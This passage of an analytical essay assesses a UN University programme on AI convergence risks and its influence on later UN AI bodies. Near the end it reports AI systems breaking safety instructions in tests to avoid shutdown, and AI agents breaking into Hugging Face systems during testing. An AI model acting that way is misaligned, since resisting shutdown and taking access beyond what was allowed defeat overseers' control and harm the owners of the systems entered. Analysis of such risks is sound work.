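She then extended the idea to laboratories that run experiments automatically. In her scenario, attackers corrupt their instructions, a dangerous product reaches the public, and a disinformation campaign turns frightened people against the medicines they need. Separate authorities usually handle laboratory safety, cybersecurity and public information, so each might see only its own part of the attack. Pauwels thought the worst damage would be the loss of trust in hospitals, food supplies and government.

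### Cyber-colonization and the poorer states

Pauwels expected a "cyber race" in which powerful states and large technology companies would compete for the world's data. The winners could then practise the "cyber-colonization" she had warned the UN's mediators about, and potentially control other countries' populations and ecosystems.

The word covers two claims. The first is that poorer countries will depend on foreigners for technology and lose control of their data, which is plausible and already partly true. The second is that whoever holds the data can steer a population. This is a much stronger claim, and Pauwels offered little evidence for it. Knowing a country's disease patterns would help a drug company or a military planner, but it would not necessarily let either control what people there do.

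In her 2019 report, Pauwels argued that states in the Global South would be the first targets. Old computer systems are easier to attack, and a government without specialists may not notice that someone has altered its records. Criminals, mercenaries and terrorist groups could then operate from such countries, so a weak state might endanger its whole region. She proposed that richer states share data, talent, technology and security practices with poorer ones in arrangements that benefit both.

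### The 2019 report and the Global Foresight Observatory

According to the University's summary, Pauwels's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* analyses trends in AI convergence and then presents scenarios of the opportunities and risks. It goes on to set out principles for responsible innovation in the multilateral system, and ends by recommending a foresight capacity inside the UN. The method is therefore qualitative. Scenarios describe how several developments might interact, so that officials can consider how they would respond and what they would wish they had done earlier.

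In the report, Pauwels also warned that many people might come to feel useless as technology changed their work, and that this would weaken social cohesion. She wanted governments to build a new social contract and invest in people's ability to withstand shocks.

Her main proposal was a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. A strategic foresight team within the UN would convene the most important public and private organisations in the field, and all of them would use the same foresight method. The Observatory would write scenarios from which the UN could develop strategies, map who was involved in each combination of technologies, and work out coherent ways to use innovation for prevention.

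In the United Nations magazine, Pauwels set out three tasks for the UN: foresight that includes the problems of diverse countries, negotiating adequate norms, and monitoring with common standards and oversight. The Observatory would have carried out the first. Pauwels wanted the UN to be a broker between "tech-leaders" and "tech-takers".

Pauwels acknowledged that companies might see little value in multilateral talks about lucrative proprietary technology, and that powerful states might resist any UN role in military AI. These obstacles are a good argument for starting with foresight, since the UN can write scenarios without a major power's consent but can hardly negotiate norms or monitor anyone without it. But the Observatory would still have needed companies to reveal what they were building, and they might have refused for the reason Pauwels gave.

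Six years later, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) proposed a similar "Global AI Foresight Network" in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*. They may have arrived at the idea independently, but they evidently thought the gap still existed.

### Nuclear forces, autonomous weapons, peace envoys and police

Four other articles in the series examined specific dual uses of AI. They were narrower than Pauwels's work and therefore easier to check.

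The most careful paper on converging risks is Boulanin's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), which points out that the connection between the two technologies goes back to the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of threat detection, missile targeting and the planning for transmitting launch orders, but they were reluctant to let machines decide to launch. The Soviet Union alone pursued a fully automated command system, Dead Hand, which it intended to use only if an attack destroyed its leadership.

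Boulanin did not expect recent AI to transform nuclear strategy soon. It mostly strengthened existing uses, and nuclear forces adopt technology slowly; the US military reportedly still used eight-inch floppy disks. Machine-learning systems are also hard to test and certify because engineers cannot easily predict their behavior. AI also could not yet find enough hidden submarines to threaten a country's ability to retaliate.

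Boulanin thought AI could either strengthen or weaken stability. Better information might prevent a miscalculation, and AI could help inspectors verify arms control agreements. But a state that merely suspected a rival of adopting AI might build more weapons, raise its alert level or automate its own launch procedures. This could happen even if the rival's system did not work or did not exist. He proposed familiar remedies, such as promises not to use nuclear weapons first, lower alert levels and more openness about modernisation.

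In *When Autonomous Weapons Meet Diplomacy*, the Brazilian diplomat Eugenio Garcia (2019) acknowledged that autonomous weapons could clear mines and spare soldiers dangerous missions. But he thought they might also start a fight by mistake before a commander could call them back, and that armed groups could get hold of them. He doubted that a machine could judge whether an attack is proportionate, as the laws of war require.

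Pauwels saw responsibility being spread among developers, users and hackers, while Garcia insisted that states must not transfer their legal obligations to machines. The two positions are compatible, since Pauwels was describing what happens in practice and Garcia what the law should require. Garcia's is more useful to a negotiator, because a treaty needs someone to hold responsible. However, the Geneva talks worked by consensus, and the advanced military powers were wary of severe restrictions. Garcia listed a political declaration, a code of conduct and a binding treaty as possible results, and took some hope from the fact that states had once used chemical weapons but later stigmatised them.

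Two UN political officers took the opposite starting point, a beneficial use. Masood and Waehlisch (2019), in *Robots Will Not Only Wage Future Wars but also Future Peace*, suggested three ways for AI to help peacemakers:

- Software that understands local dialects could follow radio and television and detect hate speech early. With chatbots, the UN could also ask thousands of people at once what they think of a proposed peace deal.
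- Satellites can measure sinking land, one of the best predictors of depleted groundwater, and so help the UN to anticipate conflicts over water.
- Models trained on public data could help envoys to test parts of an agreement before they propose it.

Masood and Waehlisch said little about misuse. A system that finds hate speech on the radio can also find criticism of the government, which is the dual-use problem that concerned Pauwels.

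The article on policing, by Odhran James McCarthy of the UN's crime and justice research institute, shows another way well-meant forecasting can go wrong. He explained that predictive policing software uses the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast where the next are likely. About 40 American agencies had used one company's product since 2012, although it remained unclear whether such tools reduced crime. If officers have watched one neighbourhood more closely than others, its records contain more crime, and the software's forecasts lead police to send more officers there, who then record still more. McCarthy also warned that communities that do not feel able to call the police may get too little protection.

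Forecasts of conflict have the same problem, because unreported violence will not appear in the data. UNU-CPR returned to the subject in January 2024 with a report on predictive technologies in conflict prevention. United Nations University presents the report as advice on handling the difficulties of adopting these technologies.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Pauwels's analysis has three weaknesses. It relies heavily on press examples. Of the 18 notes to her *UN Chronicle* article, 11 cite news reports or company and product websites, and three cite scientific journals or conferences. The analysis also gives no probabilities, and it covers such a wide range, from dolls to nuclear facilities, that almost any harm involving AI and some other technology seems to confirm it.

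The last of these matters most for long scenarios. Suppose an attack needs four steps, each with an even chance of success once the previous one has worked. The whole attack then succeeds one time in 16. This tends to be easy to miss in a vivid story, because each added detail makes the attack easier to picture but less likely to happen. Pauwels called her laboratory attack "a likely scenario" without giving a reason.

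The usual reply is that foresight aims to prepare for events, not to predict them. A hospital can rehearse for a fire without knowing how likely one is, and secure backups of laboratory data are useful in many emergencies. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has since strengthened this reply by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may receive it only when it is too late.

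That is a good reason to write scenarios, but a ministry that can afford only two safeguards out of ten also needs at least a rough ranking of those scenarios. Experts may struggle to supply one. In research for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Securing converged technologies*, 20 specialists, mostly in cybersecurity, found it difficult to engage with possible futures. They also stressed that geopolitics, markets and everyday habits shape convergence as much as the technology does.

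The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which has nearly the same title as Pauwels's report, uses a more disciplined version of her approach. It draws on workshops with over 300 participants on AI and biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded it. Like Pauwels's report, *Converging Risks* does not predict a single future, but it defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Halving a system's vulnerability therefore halves the risk, even if attackers are as capable as before. The report also advises policymakers to ask what evidence would count against a supposed risk, which Pauwels's scenarios do not specify.

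### The warnings beside the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The warning about cyber operations has held up best. The United Nations panel reported documented cases of criminals using AI to help carry out cyberattacks. Pauwels had said in a 2018 interview with the Global Observatory that AI could both automate hacking campaigns and detect them. It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers while defenders strengthen their own use of AI.

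AI and biology have converged, and the benefits have come first. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers use the results. AI has also helped with eye disease in India, an example Pauwels used. According to the panel, it has helped screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy and save thousands from blindness, with an existing care network providing treatment. The panel and the federation both discuss biological misuse as a future possibility. They are concerned that AI could give novices expert help, whereas Pauwels concentrated on sabotage of automated laboratories.

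There is less evidence on nuclear command. The federation's paper lists nuclear-adjacent systems among the high-risk uses of AI and calls for independent review, audit logs and tests of how operators behave under pressure. It also warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond. This supports Boulanin's view that the subject needs attention, but it does not show whether he was right to expect slow change.

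Forged media have spread, though their main victims differ from the politicians and voters Pauwels wrote about. The panel found that the vast majority of people targeted in deepfake pornography are women, and that sexual forgeries disproportionately harm women and children. Such attacks on female journalists can also discourage people from taking part in public life, so the political damage Pauwels feared may come partly from the humiliation of individuals.

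Something similar happened with emotional manipulation. Pauwels expected it to come from cameras and sensors that read people's feelings. The panel instead linked several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes. People told these chatbots their feelings in words, so no cameras or sensors were needed to detect them.

Her claim about poorer states has been partly confirmed. The panel judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage, and found that AI models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. It is hard to establish whether poorer states were hit first, since most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries.

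Pauwels was also only partly right that AI was escaping central control. Its use has spread widely, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) can remove its safeguards. But few organisations can build the most advanced systems. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent, and private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models. Leverage over poorer countries now comes at least as much from chips and access to models as from the health and genetic data she emphasised. A supplier can apply pressure by withdrawing computing power or access to a model, which is simpler than steering a population through its data.

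The largest omission is AI that causes harm through its own actions. In 2018 Pauwels regarded AI by itself as enhanced computation, and her scenarios always have a human attacker. Elsewhere on the platform, Wright and Ziesche did raise the risk of losing control of AI, but Masood and Waehlisch relayed the view that it was far too rudimentary to threaten humanity's existence. By 2026 the UN panel was reporting that AI systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that the world lacked reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Pauwels's division of responsibility among developers, users and hackers does not cover a system that disobeys all three.

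## Did the programme influence later UN work on AI?

The UN set up most of its current AI bodies after the programme ended, and some of them resemble what the programme's contributors had asked for. Evidence of influence could include a later UN document that cited one of the articles or Pauwels's report, or a UN body that adopted a proposal in a form specific enough to recognise. A participant might also have joined a later body and brought ideas from the programme. The strongest evidence would be an official's testimony that the programme had changed a decision.

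Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because people with the same problem tend to borrow from the same models. Its strength depends on how likely the UN was to do the same thing anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a UN scientific panel on AI was 80 per cent without the platform's influence and 90 per cent with it. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of that influence, and then saw the panel appear, should raise their estimate only to about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). A shared mistake or unusual phrase would be much stronger evidence, since two people rarely come up with the same one independently.

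### What the UN did after 2019

The main steps were these:

- *June 2019.* The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of outside experts whom Guterres had appointed in July 2018, issued five recommendations after nine months of deliberation.
- *June 2020.* Guterres based his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on that report, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. In the Roadmap he proposed an advisory body on AI.
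- *October 2023.* Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, and the United Nations had received over 2,000 nominations.
- *September 2024.* The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its first recommendation was an international scientific panel. The same month, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create such a panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance.
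- *August 2025.* The UN General Assembly established both without a vote, in resolution 79/325.
- *February to July 2026.* The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel on AI, who first met in March. They released a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which ended on 7 July.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, traces the panel and the Dialogue back through the Compact and the Advisory Body to the Roadmap. The Roadmap came out less than a year after the programme ended, so it was probably the programme's best chance to influence later UN work. But Guterres took more than three years to convene the body he had proposed, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains that timing better than anything the programme published in 2018.

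The Scientific Panel's members held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings in the three months before the July report, and the United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027. They have also begun to publish short briefs between reports. The first, which the UN announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about AI agents that, while OpenAI was testing them, broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. The panel found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable ones. The UN Innovation Network's library includes a later brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, on what countries need to benefit from AI. In it, the panel concluded that a country can build useful capacity without developing the most advanced models itself.

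The Dialogue has produced less so far. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation. In a summary published in September, the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the next meeting will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have to find "common understandings" among governments on priorities before states review the Compact in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

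### Was the Scientific Panel Miailhe's idea?

The most obvious possible influence on later UN work is Miailhe's December 2018 article, which argued for an intergovernmental panel for AI (IPAI) modelled on the climate panel, the IPCC. The table compares the proposed panel with the one that states set up in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

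| Feature | Miailhe's IPAI | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Establish facts and benchmarks | Synthesise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Role of governments | Intergovernmental, on the IPCC model | Members serve in a personal capacity; governments do not approve reports |
| Size | A large global group, many disciplines | 40 members, at most two of one nationality or affiliation |
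| Pace | Not specified | One report a year, plus briefs |
| Scope | Much broader than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Broad, but non-military only |
| Policy advice | To inform coordination and governance | Relevant to policy but not prescriptive |
| Unreviewed literature | Closer scrutiny than at the IPCC | No rule in the resolution |

The two have the same basic task and a similar breadth of expertise. The IPCC shares both features, so anyone who started from the climate panel would have arrived at them. On harder choices, the UN often departed from the IPCC model. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, but they do none of this for the Scientific Panel.

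States reached that result by bargaining. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. States did agree that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, a problem Miailhe had not discussed. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

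Miailhe's advice on unreviewed literature does not seem to have had much effect either. The sources for the panel's first report include preprints, newspaper stories and company web pages. Such sources are hard to avoid when the subject changes every few months.

France and Canada had announced their plan for a panel before Miailhe published his article, so the idea did not begin with him either. The Swiss think tank foraus took up the idea in 2019, and by 2023 there were several more versions. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, published a proposal for an intergovernmental panel that would advise the parties to a new UN convention on AI. Guterres welcomed calls from experts and governments for a new UN body and, according to United Nations University, named the climate panel as one possible model, along with the agencies for atomic energy and civil aviation.

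The same idea had many other sources, so the panel would very likely look much as it does even if Miailhe had never written for the platform. His article may have made some officials in New York familiar with the proposal, but the French and Canadian governments had far more power to do that.

### The Observatory and the UN's foresight units

Pauwels proposed a Global Foresight Observatory, a network of public and private organisations for studying AI convergence, but the UN has not created one. This proposal is in one way a better test of the programme's influence, because the idea was more distinctive.

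The UN did take up foresight in general. In 2021 Guterres proposed a Futures Laboratory and a regular report on global risks in his reform plan, *Our Common Agenda*, and the UN has since established the laboratory and published the report. The Futures Lab helps UN staff use foresight in any field. It has no special responsibility for AI convergence, and companies are not partners in it, as they would have been in the Observatory. Both reflect the belief that the UN should study possible futures systematically, but several governments, including those of Singapore and Finland, had been doing so long before 2019.

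The later programme most like the Observatory is UNU-CPR's own Anticipatory Action and Innovation, which the centre started in 2023 to strengthen its foresight work and to advise a UN that wanted to prepare better for the future. Much of its early output was about AI. But the centre had already announced foresight as part of its AI work in 2018. Since it was building up that capacity again five years later, little of the earlier effort seems to have survived Pauwels's departure.

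### Citations

Citations of the programme are scarce, even in later work on the same subject from the same centre. In September 2023, four years after the programme ended, UNU-CPR published *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, by Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, to advise the new Advisory Body. The paper's first 28 notes, which cover the introduction and most of the case for UN leadership, do not cite the platform's articles or Pauwels's report. One note cites an article called "AI and Global Governance", but this is a 2023 review by three legal and policy scholars with no connection to the series. Another cites a 2020 report by The Future Society, which Miailhe co-founded, but not his article.

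Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wrote that their paper developed a recommendation by another UN advisory board, the one on effective multilateralism, and drew on a workshop that the centre had held in July 2023 with more than 30 academics and UN staff.

The Scientific Panel's preliminary report has 386 references. The last 91, on subjects such as languages, children, mental health, AI agents and open models, include nothing from the programme. This is weak evidence against influence, because just two of those 91 are dated before 2021, and a panel summarising current research has little reason to cite policy essays from 2018. The programme may still be cited elsewhere in the list or in the Advisory Body's report, but a single citation would show only that somebody found the article useful for one point.

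### The people

The most promising place to look for influence is the later work of people who took part. Amandeep Gill spoke at the June 2018 seminar as India's disarmament ambassador. Weeks later he became one of the two heads of the secretariat for the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, and in 2022 Guterres made him technology envoy. He now coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat, according to the UN's July report. This is notable because member states had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to his office and wanted to draw on AI expertise from across the UN. He also attended the Dialogue in Geneva, where he called for a conversation that was "global, inclusive, and grounded in evidence".

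Gill therefore had the opportunity and authority to bring the programme's ideas into later UN work. But he had already chaired the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons when UNU-CPR invited him, and he spoke at the seminar as an expert. He is unlikely to have learned from one day of discussion that AI needed international governance. He does not appear to have credited the programme publicly.

Fabrizio Hochschild, who gave a keynote that day, later led the UN's follow-up to the digital cooperation panel's report. In January 2021 Guterres named him the first technology envoy, a post he held only briefly. But Guterres had already made Hochschild's office responsible for the 2018 technology strategy, so he too would have worked on these questions without UNU-CPR.

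Eugenio Garcia, who wrote about autonomous weapons for the platform, went on to work on technology for Brazil's foreign ministry, including a posting to San Francisco. As a serving diplomat, he could take ideas directly to his government. This shows that the programme attracted well-placed people, but any effect it had on them is harder to establish.

Pauwels's later work is the clearest case of an idea from the programme reaching another part of the UN. She became a senior fellow at the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a research group that works on preventing violent extremism, and kept writing about AI in combination with biological and cyber threats. In 2021 she wrote a paper for the Department of Peace Operations, part of the UN Secretariat, that applied her central concept of converging technological threats to peacekeeping. However, the paper did not lead to the Observatory or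 to any of the bodies that now deal with AI governance.

The Scientific Panel's 40 members include none of the platform's 28 known authors and no one who gave an opening statement at the 2018 seminar. The panel's first brief also dealt with a danger that the programme had mostly left aside, and the events of 2026 clearly prompted the choice of subject.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, the UNU-CPR data scientist who led research for the Advisory Body, is a different person from Eleonore Pauwels. Before joining UNU, Fournier-Tombs worked at the UN's humanitarian data centre and the World Bank, and founded a research lab at the University of Ottawa. She headed the foresight programme that UNU-CPR started in 2023. According to United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*, she was to coordinate research support for the body's members on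 AI risks, opportunities and possible forms of governance.

Her appointment is good evidence that the centre influenced later UN work, or at least took part in it, but much weaker evidence that the 2018–2019 programme influenced it. The University's announcement attributes her selection to her own research and does not mention the earlier series. The University's role in the Scientific Panel is similar evidence. Three of its staff help to draft and edit the panel's texts, and they answer to the panel on content. The 2018 programme may have helped UNU-CPR become known for working on AI, but the centre's work from 2023 onwards is enough to explain these roles.

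The University has not claimed more than this. When it announced an article by Fournier-Tombs about the new panel, in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, it credited "years of groundwork" to the Advisory Body, although it had good reason to advertise its own foresight.

### Reception outside the UN, and two readings

The programme had a modest readership outside the UN. The World Economic Forum, SIPRI and Euronews all published or used work by its contributors. The University's own magazine also republished work from the programme, but that is little evidence of outside interest. Bryson's article has probably had the most lasting influence among scholars. Philosophers debating whether anyone can properly be said to trust an AI system have cited it, including Mark Ryan in 2020. The article contributed to that debate, which has little to do with how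 the UN organises itself.

On a generous reading, the programme helped prepare for later UN work on AI. In June 2018 it brought together a future technology envoy, the UN's disarmament chief, company researchers and critics of the industry for a day, when few diplomats in New York were following AI closely. It then gave diplomats short, readable articles about panels, standards and human rights several years before states had to negotiate on these subjects. Influence of this kind is rarely cited, so the lack of citations does not rule it out.

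On the sceptical reading, UNU-CPR was one of many organisations saying similar things, and the UN would have taken the same course without it. France and Canada were already promoting a panel, ITU held a much larger annual summit, and Guterres appointed his own panel on digital cooperation three months before the platform opened. The connection between each of these and later decisions is better documented.

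The sceptical reading fits the evidence better for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, which are known to have originated elsewhere. It is too dismissive of Pauwels's work on convergence, which reached at least one UN department, if only because she took it there. Gill and Hochschild, two of the officials who attended in 2018, could say what they took from it, and a short interview with either would be more useful than comparing more texts.
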